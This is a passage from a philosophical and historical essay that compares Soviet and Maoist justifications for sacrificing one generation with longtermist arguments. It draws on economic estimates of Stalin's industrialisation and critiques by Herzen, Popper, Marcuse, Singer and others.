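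Between 1928 and 1932, the output that farms got from a given amount of labour and equipment fell by 19%. Grain seizures disrupted the work. Officials exiled or killed the peasants they called kulaks, who were often the best farmers, and so much livestock died that farms ran short of horses for ploughing. About 6 million people died in the famine that followed, most of them in the countryside. Preobrazhensky had written of taking part of what peasants had left after meeting their own needs, but the state took grain that people needed to stay alive.

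Productivity outside farming fell even more, by 33% between 1928 and 1933. The new workers had few skills, the police arrested engineers, and factories had to make farm machinery to replace the lost animals. If the machines in the example had built a third less each year, the gains would have made up for the sacrifice in the eighteenth year instead of the twelfth. Total output stagnated, and the country didn't fulfil the first five-year plan. By the mid-1930s the government had retreated to more balanced policies, and by 1940 farm productivity was back on its old trend.

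### Stalin's argument from survival

Stalin gave his best-known defence of the pace of industrialisation in February 1931, before the worst of the famine. In *The Tasks of Business Executives* (1931), a speech to a conference of factory directors, engineers and foremen, he pressed his listeners to keep their promise to raise industrial output by 45% that year. The target for 1930 had been 31 to 32%, but output had grown by 25%.

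Stalin said that people sometimes asked whether the country could slow down a little. He answered that it could not, because those who fall behind "get beaten". He listed the Mongols, Turks, Swedes, Poles and Lithuanians, British and French, and Japanese, who he said had beaten old Russia because it was backward. "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries," he said, and the country had to catch up in ten years or "we shall go under" ("we shall be crushed" in another translation).

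This is different from asking people to go short so that their grandchildren can be rich, because the people making the sacrifice would themselves benefit from preventing conquest. Germany did invade, on 22 June 1941, ten years and four months after the speech, and the war killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens.

But a real danger justifies a sacrifice only if the sacrifice reduces the danger and no less harmful method would reduce it as much. Stalin didn't compare his plan with a gentler one. He treated any slower pace as defeat, although his methods made farms and factories less productive for several years. The people who starved in 1933 did not live to benefit from the tanks the Soviet Union had in 1941.

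Besides appealing to survival, he told the managers that they had a still more important duty to the workers of the whole world, who supported the Soviet Union because its success would free them too. By this reasoning, Soviet peasants were making sacrifices for revolution in other countries as well as for their own defence.

### Communism by 1980

Soviet leaders also made promises with dates. They spent more than twenty years drafting a party programme that would tell people when life would get better, though most of the drafts stayed secret (Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger, *Building communism by numbers*).

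| Year | Where the goal appeared | Goal | Date due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Stalin's speech | Make up the 50 or 100 years' lag behind advanced countries | 1941 |
| 1938 | Draft programme, unpublished | Overtake the United States in steel and electricity | 1955 |
| 1947 | Draft programmes, unpublished | Overtake the main capitalist countries in manufacturing per person | about 1967 |
| 1961 | Published programme | Overtake the United States in output per person | 1970 |
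| 1961 | Published programme | Build communism "in the main" | 1980 |

These are different goals, so we can't say that the party just moved one deadline. But each time, the target date was nine to twenty years away, and each draft included a new reason to put heavy industry first. In 1938 the reason was the coming clash with the capitalist world, and in 1947 it was the lesson of the war that had just ended.

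Dmitry Manuilsky's 1938 draft included Friedrich Engels's prediction that under communism the state would wither away and end up in a museum. Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" twice in the margin beside it. This is rare direct evidence that a leader didn't believe part of the future his party was promising. He may still have believed other parts, because in 1947 he pressed the drafters for more precise figures on living standards, which would be odd if he thought all of it was fiction.

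The Soviet Communist Party's October 1961 programme ended with a pledge that the present generation of Soviet people would live under communism. Nikita Khrushchev presented it to the party congress in a speech that appears in *Communism—Peace and Happiness for the Peoples* (1963). He said that all the hardships people had borne for the cause would now be "rewarded a hundred-fold". Some comrades had wondered whether twenty years was too long to wait for communism. He compared communism to a bowl of abundance and replied that declaring it before the bowl was full would only discredit the idea.

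Khrushchev also told the delegates that the new plan wouldn't require sacrifices like those of the 1930s, because the country now had its heavy industry and could turn more of it towards consumers. The plan was for factories that equipped heavy industry to produce about six times as much in 1980 as in 1960, and for those that equipped light industry, farming and housing to produce about thirteen times as much. In the earlier example, this is the point when the planners start switching to clothing.

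The promises were unusually specific. Planners expected the average person to eat 85 kilograms of meat a year by 1975, up from about 32 in 1958, and 106 kilograms of fruit by 1980, up from 10. The programme promised to end the housing shortage by 1980. Fokin and colleagues see it as a kind of social contract, in which the party offered measurable gains in place of elections. Khrushchev had warned the drafters against promises "we will not be able to keep", but then insisted on overtaking the United States by 1970.

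That didn't happen by 1970 or later. Growth slowed during the 1970s, and communism had not arrived by 1980. The Communist Party of the Soviet Union later removed the pledge about the present generation from its programme, but the revised edition of the 1980s still called communism the party's "ultimate goal". When the new programme first appeared, *The Khrushchev Code*, in the American magazine Time, had already described some of Lenin's old promises as "simply postponed for another 20 years". A Kremlin speechwriter, Elizar Kuskov, reportedly joked that the slogan about the present generation would survive for centuries.

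The critics' charge of endless deferral fits this record fairly well, except that the party gave dates, so people could see that it had failed. Fokin and colleagues think the published targets also limited what later reformers could do. No one alive today could see a promise about the year 5000 fail. But the party's dates did not help people who had already made sacrifices. A worker who was 20 when Stalin gave his speech would have been 69 in 1980.

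### East Germany's slogan

East Germany's rulers asked for less and promised the benefits sooner. In June 1953 workers there rose up, at first against higher work quotas, and Soviet tanks put down the uprising. That September Frida Hockauf, a weaver in the town of Zittau, called on others to produce more, with a slogan that became famous as "As we work today, so shall we live tomorrow". The party journal Neuer Weg (1979) gives her words slightly differently, as a statement about how "we working people" would live. By 1954 or 1955 the ruling party, the SED, had put the line on its official list of slogans. In the record of its congress, the SED (1958) was still telling people to start from Hockauf's slogan and now work "like socialists".

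Taken literally, the slogan describes something close to ordinary saving, because the people who work, rather than later generations, are the ones who will live better. A worker could judge within a few years whether the bargain was good, and many decided it wasn't. Roughly three million people had left for the West before the government closed the border in Berlin in 1961.

### The Great Leap Forward

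In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China in a few years. According to research cited by Cheremukhin and colleagues, the Soviet example had inspired it. The government forced peasants into huge communes, moved farm workers into steelmaking and construction, and took grain based on inflated harvest reports.

The slogans promised an immense reward for a short period of hardship. A photograph caption in MoMA's *The Great Leap Forward, China, 1958* attributes to Mao a call to "work like the devil for three years" to change the face of most of China. It attributes to Liu Shaoqi, one of the party's top leaders, the slogan "Several years of hard life, a thousand years of happiness." Almost all of those thousand years would belong to people not yet born, so Liu's promise is the closest of these to the longtermist's comparison of a small present with a vast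 future.

Nobody could have known the quantities the slogan promised, and the hard years were much worse than it implied. Columbia University's *The Great Leap Forward and Its Failure* (2024) gives estimates of 15 to 43 million deaths in the Great Leap Forward famine, and *Great Leap Forward (1958-1961)*, a page on the campaign's posters, gives 30 to 40 million. The range is wide because researchers have to estimate how many deaths went unrecorded and how many people would have died in those years anyway. China had about 650 million people at the time, so even the lowest figure is more than 2% of the population. A poster from about 1960, in the middle of the famine, promised that the communes would bring ten thousand years of happiness.

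From 1961, Liu was among the leaders who took charge of repairing the damage. China later became far richer, but most of that growth came after 1978, when the government let farming families sell part of their harvest again. The prosperity came largely from undoing the policy that had caused the hard years, so those years weren't a sacrifice that made it possible.

### Whether Soviet citizens gained in the end

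The Soviet case is harder, because the country did industrialise. Between 1928 and 1940, investment's share of output doubled and about 30% of the labour force moved out of farming. In 1962 the economic historian Alec Nove asked whether Stalin had been necessary for this. Cheremukhin and colleagues tried to answer his question quantitatively.

They used a growth model with two sectors, farming and everything else, of a kind economists normally apply to market economies. Because the Soviet Union wasn't one, they worked out what barriers would make a market economy behave as the Soviet one did. For example, if factory workers produce much more than farm workers but few people move, the economy behaves as though there were a heavy tax on leaving the village. They measured these barriers, which they call wedges, for Stalin's economy from 1928 to 1940 and for Tsarist Russia from 1885 to 1913.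 Then they simulated a Russia that had kept the Tsarist barriers and the Tsarist growth of productivity, and compared how well people lived there with how well they lived under Stalin.

In 1928–40, people under Stalin were worse off than they would have been if the Tsarist economy had continued, by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption. After that they were about 16% better off than they would have been under the Tsarist economy, because it had become easier to invest and to move into industry. For someone born in 1928, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a loss of 1%.

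Stalin was responsible for only part of the 24%. Fourteen of the 24 points come from the country's shortage of capital in 1928, when it had much less than the Tsarist trend would have given it, mostly because of the world war, the revolution and the civil war. Cheremukhin and colleagues regard their figures as the least harm that Stalin's policies can have done. They leave out political repression, and they follow an average consumer, although the countryside bore most of the famine. They also assume, in Stalin's favour, that productivity would have grown after 1940 at its pre-1913 rate.

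The 1% loss depends heavily on how much later gains count. In the working paper the person born in 1928 lives forever, so the figure combines a dozen bad years with an endless run of better ones. The two nearly cancel only because the model discounts later consumption. A rough calculation suggests that the three numbers are consistent with a discount rate of about 4% a year. At the 1% that Arrow favoured, the same loss and gain would add up to a net benefit of about 11%, and with no discounting, as Ramsey advocated, the net benefit would be the full 16%.

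On this comparison with Tsarist Russia, and leaving out the repression, anyone who thinks future people count equally would have to accept the awkward conclusion that Stalin's industrialisation was worth it. A critic who wants to condemn it in terms of total welfare needs to compare it with something else.

Cheremukhin and colleagues offer two such comparisons. Japan had about the same income per head as Russia before the First World War and similar barriers in its economy, but its industrial productivity grew faster between the wars. In the simulation, someone born in 1928 is about 31% better off with Japan's economy than with the Soviet one, and Japan stays ahead after 1940, so the choice of discount rate matters much less. But nobody knows whether Russia would have developed as Japan did.

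The other comparison is closer to a choice that Soviet leaders actually had. If they had kept the NEP, there would have been no collectivisation and no collapse in productivity, although it would have remained hard to move from farms into industry. On the cautious assumption that productivity then grew at the Tsarist rate, people would have been about as well off as they were under Stalin, without the famine. If it had grown at the Japanese rate, they would have been 20% better off.

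The version the four economists published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2017 kept the two-sector model and the data on both regimes. It again found little sign of a "Big Push", the theory that moving a great many resources into industry at once makes industry more productive. Its abstract doesn't repeat the 24%, the 16% or the 1%, so it is safer to treat those as estimates from the working paper.

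Robert Allen's *Farm to Factory* (2003) is the best-known account that is more favourable to the Soviet planners. Allen also simulated alternative histories, but he did so by writing rules for how the economy's main quantities change from year to year and then altering them. He also starts from a different premise. He thinks Russia "would have remained" backward without the revolution and the five-year plans, and that state direction produced growth in an economy that would otherwise have stagnated. If that is right, extending the Tsarist trend overstates how well Russia would have done without them, and the gain from Soviet industrialisation was larger than Cheremukhin and colleagues found.

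Yet Allen agrees that continuing the NEP would have been better than what Stalin did. One can think the Soviet state was right to industrialise, and even to ask people to save a great deal, and still think that collectivisation and the deaths it caused were unnecessary.

The last argument left to a defender of Stalin is that his methods helped defeat Germany. The simulations model how both economies would have developed in peace, so they don't count the benefit of that victory. By the end of the 1930s the Soviet Union had more capital and labour in industry than the Tsarist trend would have produced, and that must have helped in the war. But to justify the methods, the defender would have to show that the Soviet Union would have lost the war if it had kept the NEP, with millions more people alive and its farms intact.

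## The argument against sacrificing one generation for later ones

The Russian socialist Alexander Herzen wrote the best-known protest against making the living suffer for people who will come later, nearly eighty years before the first Soviet five-year plan. He had moved to Paris in 1847 and saw the revolutions of 1848 fail. His response, *From the Other Shore* (1850), consists partly of conversations between an idealistic young man and an older sceptic. The young man insists that progress is the goal of history, and the sceptic asks who, in that case, everyone is working for.

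The sceptic compares progress to Moloch, a god in the Bible to whom parents sacrifice their children. As the workers approach, Moloch backs away and tells them that everything on earth will be beautiful after they die. The sceptic asks whether the young man wants people alive today to be caryatids, statues of women that serve as columns, "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". He also compares them to galley slaves who wade through mud, hauling a barge with "progress in the future" written on its bows. When some drop, others take up the ropes, but as much of the journey remains as at the start, because progress is infinite. He concludes that an infinitely remote end is "a trap", and that an end should be nearer, at the very least the labourer's wage or pleasure in the work. The full passage appears in Understanding Society's *Alexander Herzen's radical liberalism*.

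The images of the caryatids and the barge illustrate different objections. In the first, people hold up a floor on which others eventually dance, and the objection is that those holding it up never will. In the second, the barge never arrives, so nobody gains. Proof that later generations did become rich would answer the second objection but not the first.

### How Isaiah Berlin used Herzen

Most English-speaking readers know the passage through Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas. In his 1956 introduction to the book, Berlin described it as an attack on the duty, then preached by almost every left-wing orator in Europe, to sacrifice oneself or others for Equality, Humanity or Progress. He thought such words had replaced the old gods who demanded human sacrifice. In a 1968 essay for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Herzen thought sacrificing the present to distant ends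 must always be cruel and futile.

During the Cold War, Berlin's reading of Herzen was obviously aimed at communism. Communists read Herzen differently, because Lenin had counted him among the forerunners of the Bolsheviks. According to Isaiah Berlin Online's *A note on El'sberg's criticism of IB's writings on Herzen* (2022), the Soviet scholar El'sberg attacked Berlin's introduction in 1963 in defence of Lenin's view. Berlin later recalled complaining about such attacks to two visiting Soviet scholars, one of whom told him that the attacks did him "nothing but the greatest honour".

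*The Invisible Future* (2025), by Six Foot Turkey, raises a more awkward objection. The blogger shares Berlin's politics but couldn't find Berlin's Herzen in the book. The sceptic who speaks the famous lines also predicts a revolution that will destroy the innocent along with the guilty, as the volcano destroyed Pompeii, and he doesn't ask anyone to prevent it. Herzen, writing in his own voice, admits that he can't say what socialism will be like and points out that Columbus didn't know where he was going either. The blogger grants that later essays in the book reject martyrdom and that Herzen insists "the republic is for man, not man for the republic".

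Berlin acknowledged this side of Herzen in his 1968 essay, which says that Herzen believed to the end of his life in a violent revolution and in its "historic justice". Aileen Kelly's biography may explain how Lenin and Berlin could both claim him. According to a review of it in The New York Review of Books, Herzen swung between utopian hopes and ironic realism, and he gave both speakers in his dialogues opinions he had held himself. The caryatid passage is therefore good evidence that Herzen took the idea seriously, but weaker evidence that it was his settled political position.

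The objection also shows that the argument needs another premise, that living people have a claim on the rest of us. Without it, one can hold, as the sceptic does, that every generation is complete in itself and doesn't exist for the sake of a later one, and still infer that we needn't regret its destruction. He reasons that it has already had whatever value it was going to have.

### Popper on ideal societies

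That claim comes from Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher best known for his work on science. He called his book *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) part of his "war effort". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought totalitarians of every period believe that some collective's needs come before those of living persons. The collective was a race for the Nazis and a class for Soviet communists. Popper used the term "utopian engineering" for rebuilding a whole society to match an ideal blueprint. He preferred "piecemeal engineering", which means making limited reforms and correcting them when they go wrong.

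In *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in June 1947, Popper explained why he expected even kind planners to become violent:

1. A plan is rational only if it serves some end, so utopian planners choose an ideal society first and then work towards it.
2. Neither science nor argument can prove that one ideal society is better than another.
3. So planners can't always persuade people who have a different ideal, and must crush those they can't win over.
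4. Building the ideal society takes a long time, and people change their minds along the way, especially when everything around them is changing.
5. If the aim changes halfway, the sacrifices so far may turn out to have led in the wrong direction.
6. So planners have to keep the aim fixed through propaganda, censorship and force.

Popper thought governments should attack particular evils directly, for example by fighting poverty with a minimum income and epidemics with hospitals and medical schools. He argued that people agree much more easily on what is intolerable than on what would be ideal, because those who are suffering can describe it. He concluded that public policy should deal with misery and that people should pursue happiness privately. Our fellow human beings have a claim to our help now, he wrote, and "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". He didn't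 object to ambitious reform, and he hoped for an international court and police force that could stop wars.

The steps to violence follow only if planners refuse to revise their aim. Voters in a democracy often disagree about ultimate aims and settle for compromises. A government could work towards a better society for a century while letting every new parliament change the plan, and Popper's argument doesn't show that it would have to use violence against anyone.

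The Polish philosopher Leszek Kolakowski (1982) identified the danger more exactly in *The Death of Utopia Reconsidered*, where he used "utopia" only for a final condition that nobody could improve on. He argued that people's wants conflict and keep growing, so anyone who tries to establish perfect brotherhood has to suppress the conflicts and will end up with despotism. But he thought an ideal could be useful as a guide even if we'll never reach it. If he is right, the danger comes from believing that an end is final, and an aim isn't dangerous merely because it is far away.

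### Four premises and two cases

Herzen and Popper give several separate reasons against sacrificing the living, and people who quote them often run these together:

1. The end recedes, so people give things up for something that nobody ever reaches.
2. The end is uncertain, but the suffering is certain.
3. Every generation has an equal claim, so nobody may single one out to pay for the rest.
4. Making people suffer for the happiness of later people treats them merely as a means.

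We can test them on two imaginary cases. In one, a government makes people consume half of what they could for thirty years to give their descendants an ideal society. In the other, there is a 1% chance that a disease will kill everyone within thirty years, and governments could remove the danger for $250 billion, a tiny share of one year's world output.

Nobody can say when a society has become ideal, so the government in the first case can always find a reason to continue after thirty years. Popper pointed out that the same principle would then justify sacrificing each later period for the one after it. He added that in the very long run humanity's future can be nothing more splendid than extinction. However, this objection applies only to plans without a stopping point, so a government that really did stop after thirty years would escape it.

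Preventing the disease has a clear result, and it immediately protects the people who pay for it. Another disease may threaten their grandchildren, who will have to pay too, but each generation gets its own survival in return. If the disease weren't due for three hundred years, those who paid would get nothing. They would be like the caryatids, but not like the slaves hauling the barge, because their goal would have a date.

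One argument against sacrificing a generation for an ideal society is that the society may never arrive, and if it does, the people living in it may not want it. But the disease is uncertain too, and there is a 99% chance that the $250 billion will turn out to have been unnecessary. If uncertainty were enough to rule out a sacrifice, nobody could justify paying for a fire brigade. Popper himself wanted governments to build medical schools, which mostly help people who aren't ill yet. The disease differs from the ideal society because hardly anyone doubts that preventing it would be good, and people in 2050 are very unlikely to disagree.

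The size of the chance still matters. In the imaginary case, the programme saves 80 million of the eight billion people now alive in expectation, at about $3,100 each, which is slightly cheaper than saving them with bed nets. For actual pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $250 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 2.2 million, which would save some 3,600 present lives in expectation, at about $69 million each. This figure leaves out the people whom better health systems would save from ordinary epidemics. Still, the case for spending the money specifically to prevent extinction depends almost entirely on people who aren't born yet.

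Popper wrote that all generations have "an equal right to be considered". Longtermists agree, and their argument starts from this premise. If generations have equal claims, we can't justify treating the living as less important than their descendants or ignoring the descendants, so equality alone doesn't give the living priority.

Popper derives the priority from other rules. He says that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next, and that we should never balance one person's misery against somebody else's happiness. He also denies that the number of generations who would benefit makes any difference. This amounts to rejecting aggregation, so the thirty years of hardship would be wrong however many people enjoyed the ideal society.

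The same rules support action against the disease, because it endangers everyone now alive. Popper took such dangers seriously, warning early in the 1947 address that nuclear weapons might destroy civilisation within a decade. He later said he would change only the timing, to the second decade after the war. But his rules give no weight to the happy lives that people in later centuries would miss. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that caring only about misery, as a complete moral theory, would have an absurd result, since a ruler who could kill everyone painlessly would be obliged to do so. Popper could answer that he was advising governments on what to do first, not ranking possible worlds. That answers Smart's objection, but it also means he hasn't shown that future lives count for nothing.

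A government that takes food from a farmer to pay for a steelworks is using the farmer as a means, since the farmer loses the food and may never benefit. On Herzen's and Popper's view, this would be wrong even if the ideal society were certain to arrive on time, and so would starving a province to pay for research into a disease that could kill everyone. Popper does not say how bad a catastrophe would have to be before such treatment became permissible, and most people would accept at least some coercion, such as quarantine, to stop the disease.

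This premise is harder to apply to a donor who pays for pandemic research instead of bed nets. The donor has failed to help the child who goes without a net, but hasn't used the child for anything. Someone who thinks the donor acted wrongly therefore has to appeal to a duty to help the poor, such as the one Singer defended, because the image of the caryatids doesn't establish one.

Popper's complaint about collectives might still apply to how some longtermists talk. Ord, for example, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If that potential mattered beyond the lives of the people who would fulfil it, longtermists would be putting a collective above persons. The usual longtermist calculations avoid this problem because they are based on individual lives.

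### Marcuse's reply

The German-American Marxist Herbert Marcuse thought Popper was wrong about why mass violence happens. Popper dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". In his review of the book, *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, Marcuse (1959) replied that such beliefs explain very little. He argued that the Nazis wanted to expand, which they couldn't do within a democracy that had a large labour opposition, and that their violence grew with the sacrifices they imposed on the population. In the Soviet Union, he argued, mass killing accompanied the first five-year plan because the government was forcing collective farms and industry on a hostile or apathetic population, and was in a hurry because it feared capitalist and above all fascist states.

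Marcuse also denied that Marx was a utopian in Popper's sense. Marx had only briefly outlined the institutions socialism would need at the start, and he never called socialism an ideal society. Marcuse also claimed that societies with many parties and gradual reforms waste and destroy lives in a planned way too, so Popper's preferred politics is no guarantee against violence.

The historical record partly supports Marcuse. Stalin defended the pace of industrialisation mainly by pointing to foreign enemies, and the Soviet programme most like a blueprint came out only in 1961, when the party was asking for much smaller sacrifices. But China's leaders promised a thousand years of happiness just before the famine there. A distant ideal can also make officials slower to admit that a policy has failed, even if the ideal isn't why they adopted it.

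Popper's moral claim doesn't depend on who is right about the causes. If it is wrong to starve one generation for the benefit of another, it is wrong whether officials do it to build a utopia or to arm the country. But Marcuse's reply makes the contrast between the two cases less reassuring for longtermists. They can say that they want to prevent a catastrophe rather than build a paradise, but Stalin also said that he was preventing a catastrophe. The disease programme differs from Stalin's because it costs very little and nobody has to die for it, and longtermists have to show that this is also true of their own proposals.

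### Another thousand years

Masrani (2020) uses Popper's address to criticize the early draft in which Greaves and MacAskill wrote that we can often ignore an action's effects in the first hundred or even thousand years. Masrani objects that this would let us disregard one another forever, since there will always be a next thousand years. Herzen's image of the barge makes the same point. Masrani adds, however, that MacAskill has personally done more good than most public figures.

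Masrani also argues that longtermists can adjust their numbers until spending on the future comes out ahead. In one of the draft's examples, a $10,000 gift to make a possible world government slightly better for its people saves 100 lives in expectation, while the same gift spent on nets saves about three. The calculation assumes a quadrillion future people, and Masrani points out that with ten trillion the gift would have saved only one life, fewer than nets. Someone could even use the same trick against work on existential risk, by inventing a class of "super x-risks" with still more at stake.

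Another objection is that nobody can assign probabilities to the whole future. It could go infinitely many ways, which Masrani compares to an endless row of balls that alternate between black and white. Half seem to be black, but if we rearrange the same balls so that two black ones come before each white one, two thirds do, so the proportion has no meaning. Masrani is right about proportions, but people don't have to find probabilities by counting possible futures. Next year could also go infinitely many ways, and insurers can still estimate how many houses will burn down.

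Popper had a better argument for the same conclusion. What people know affects what they do, and we can't know today what people will discover later, so we can't predict the course of history. Masrani notes that someone in the year 1200 could not have thought of the internet, let alone given it a low probability. Similarly, Chugg writes in *What we don't owe the future* that our problems would have been "unrecognizable" to anyone in the year 1000 who tried to influence the present.

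This counts heavily against detailed plans for the distant future. It counts much less against preventing extinction, because extinction would rule out whatever people in the year 3000 would have wanted, so we don't need to know what that is. Longtermists can accept that a person in the year 1000 could have done nothing useful about extinction, because they think the present is unusual.

Greaves and MacAskill answer the charge that there is always another thousand years to put ahead of the present by limiting their claim to the world today. The case for putting the far future first weakens if the main risks pass or if people have already done the cheap and useful work on them.

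Asteroid detection shows how this could happen. Suppose 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the estimate that leaves out space settlement. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, every $100 NASA spent on its early surveys then saved about 0.05 lives in expectation, twice as many as $100 spent on malaria nets. The surveys found most of the large asteroids, and spending another $100 to look for the rest would do hundreds of times less good than spending it on nets. So a longtermist who accepted this estimate would have funded asteroid detection first and then switched to helping people alive today.

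But if every century brings new weapons or diseases as threatening as the last century's, people will always have another catastrophe to prevent. Thorstad's calculation then applies, and the future that anyone can expect to save is much shorter, so the case for giving it priority is weaker from the start. Each generation's sacrifices would also partly protect its own survival, which is much closer to Herzen's labourer's wage than to the barge.

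The priority could also end if the world settled into a good condition that later people couldn't easily change, leaving longtermists little to influence. A follower of Popper would probably not welcome this answer, because Popper accused Plato of wanting to stop all political change and thought no argument could settle which ideal society deserves to last. MacAskill himself has warned against fixing one set of values too early. But if people should keep the future open, there will always be ways to improve it, and longtermists who want to do that, rather than prevent extinction, still have to explain to Masrani when the sacrifices would stop.

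## Whether longtermism repeats the communist reasoning

Masrani complains that longtermists will always find another reason to put off helping the living. Singer raises a more serious objection, that people may use the far future to justify harming the living. His essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had argued that we may be at the very beginning of the short period in which life spreads from one planet across the galaxy. If so, people's choices this century could determine whether billions of stars are inhabited for billions of years.

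Singer accepts that this could be true but worries about how people will use the idea. Next to a future of that size, he writes, every problem short of extinction can shrink "to almost nothing", and almost anything that improves our chances of survival can seem justified. Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and the Nazis thought that a "Thousand-Year Reich" was reason enough to exterminate or enslave people they considered inferior. Singer says he isn't suggesting that anyone who now believes in the hinge of history would condone atrocities, but he adds that Marx never expected a regime governing in his name to terrorise its people.

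It is easy to run together three claims here:

- Longtermists reason in the same way as people who defended communist violence.
- Longtermism is dangerous, whether or not it is true, because somebody may use it to excuse atrocities.
- Today's longtermists would commit or support atrocities.

Singer makes the claim about danger, implies the claim about reasoning, and denies making the claim about today's longtermists. We can use imaginary cases to test how people reason, but we need to look at history and institutions to judge how dangerous a view is.

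### Problems that shrink by comparison

Singer credits the point about shrinking to Torres, whose article in Current Affairs illustrates it with a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and doing some good for one in every ten trillion of the 10²³ people who might live if humanity settled the galaxies around us. The second group is ten billion people, ten times the first, so a longtermist should choose to help them. Torres also quotes Bostrom's remark that even the world wars and the Black Death are "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

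Torres puts the civilian deaths of the Second World War at 40 million, or one for every 25 billion of the 10¹⁸ future people in Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate. But this comparison doesn't make the war any less terrible for the people it killed, or give longtermists a reason to be indifferent to another one. The size of the future matters only when preventing the war competes with something else, as helping the poor does in Torres's example.

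Even then, the example is about whom to help, whereas Stalin's officials harmed the peasants by taking their grain. To find out whether longtermists reason as Stalin's defenders did, we need a case in which someone does terrible harm and the promised future really follows.

### Hobsbawm's answer

The British historian Eric Hobsbawm considered such a case in 1994. He had joined the Communist Party as a student in the 1930s and stayed in it until shortly before it dissolved in 1991. In a BBC interview, Michael Ignatieff asked whether his commitment in 1934 would have changed if he had known that millions of people were dying in the Soviet experiment. Hobsbawm answered, "Probably not." He said that people everywhere were suffering and dying at the time, and that he would still have backed the chance of a new world, even one "born in great suffering".

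In the fuller transcript in Left from the West's *In Defence of Eric Hobsbawm* (2012), Hobsbawm also said that the Russian people's sacrifices were excessive and "probably only marginally worthwhile", because the Soviet Union had not turned out to be the beginning of a world revolution. Ignatieff asked whether the loss of fifteen or twenty million people might have been justified if the "radiant tomorrow" had come about. According to Massie's *Eric Hobsbawm and the Fatal Appeal of Revolution*, Hobsbawm answered yes.

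Hobsbawm gave a very different judgement in *Age of Extremes*, his history of the twentieth century, where he wrote that the number of Soviet victims was "beyond palliation, let alone justification". His biographer, Richard Evans, reconciles the two by pointing out that Hobsbawm's apparent defence of the killings rested on a hypothetical, not on what had happened. Gray replies in *No Apologies*, a review of the biography, that the hypothetical was what mattered, because the question was how anyone could justify mass murder by "a nebulous vision".

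Hobsbawm had a better argument than this suggests. In 1995, Sue Lawley asked him on the radio programme *Desert Island Discs* whether the communist cause had been worth even millions of lives. According to Maume (2012), in *Archive on 4*, he replied that people had felt the same about fighting the Second World War. When she objected that killing in war was different from killing your own people, he said, "Dead is dead." The blogger at Left from the West, following the economics writer Chris Dillow, adds that people who defend the invasion of Iraq or the atomic bombing of Japan also weigh some lives against the future wellbeing of others. So if Hobsbawm's answer was monstrous, his willingness to weigh lives isn't enough to explain why.

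Gray thinks the war was different because it was necessary to meet a mortal threat and had an achievable goal, the destruction of the Nazi state. But Ignatieff's question assumed that the good society would be achieved, which also removed most of the other standard objections, such as that the planners were wrong about the future or kept postponing the good society. The only question left is whether it can be right to kill millions of people for an enormous good.

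Someone who judged acts only by their expected value would agree with Hobsbawm, and wouldn't need the good society to be certain. Suppose 10¹⁴ people are still to come and the revolution would make each of their lives 1% better, a total gain equivalent to 10¹² lives. If the revolution would kill 20 million people, it would be worth attempting if it had more than one chance in 50,000 of succeeding, unless something better was available.

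Longtermists don't have to judge acts in this way, but core longtermist principles don't rule out Hobsbawm's answer. The claim that the long-term future is a key moral priority is compatible with any view about which means we may use. Greaves and MacAskill's claim about which options are best may even support him, since a radiant future for trillions of people could be better overall than a future with neither the deaths nor the radiance. They leave projects that do net harm in the near future out of their comparison with bed nets, but this only limits what they compare and doesn't prohibit such projects. The stakes-sensitivity argument applies only when no serious side constraint stands in the way, so it neither requires nor forbids killing the twenty million.

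The prohibition on killing people for a better future therefore has to come from ordinary morality. A longtermist who believes in side constraints can reply to Hobsbawm that the radiant future might have been a better outcome, but that killing people to get it would still have been wrong.

### Two replies about the guillotine

Greaves and MacAskill address the problem in a footnote. They ask whether longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good consequences in the long run, by bringing about a more liberal and democratic world. Greaves and MacAskill give two reasons for thinking that it wouldn't:

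- **Constraints.** It is much more plausible that rules against such serious wrongs hold absolutely, or nearly so. At the least, the good that an act can be expected to do isn't enough by itself to justify breaking them.
- **Harmless routes.** In almost all cases, some other option would do a similar amount of long-term good without breaking the rule. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

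The point about harmless routes fits the Soviet record fairly well, since economists who disagree about Stalin's industrialisation agree that continuing the earlier market policy would have been better. But Stalin never looked for a gentler plan, and a harmless route protects people only if those in power look for it and recognise it in time.

The word "similar" is also a problem. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, a difference of one part in a million between two plans is worth 100 million lives. Someone who only maximises expected value would choose a plan that killed 20 million people over a harmless plan that was worse by that margin. Longtermists who rely on harmless routes therefore also need a constraint against causing such harm.

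A case with no harmless option shows how much the constraint can do on its own. Suppose an engineered virus has infected a town of 10,000 people, and nobody can tell who has it. If the army seals the town, everyone inside will die, including healthy people who could have left safely. If it doesn't, there is a one in ten chance that the virus will spread and kill everyone on Earth.

An absolute rule against trapping innocent people would require the army to let them leave the town. Few of us would accept that, since it would kill 800 million people in expectation, even counting only those now alive. So the rule is probably not absolute. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, point out that even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override people's rights.

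Now suppose the chance that the virus spreads is one in ten million. Sealing the town would save 800 present lives in expectation and kill 10,000 people, so anyone who counted only the living would leave it open. But if we also count 10¹⁴ future people, sealing the town saves about ten million lives in expectation. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, a chance of one in 100 quadrillion would give the same result.

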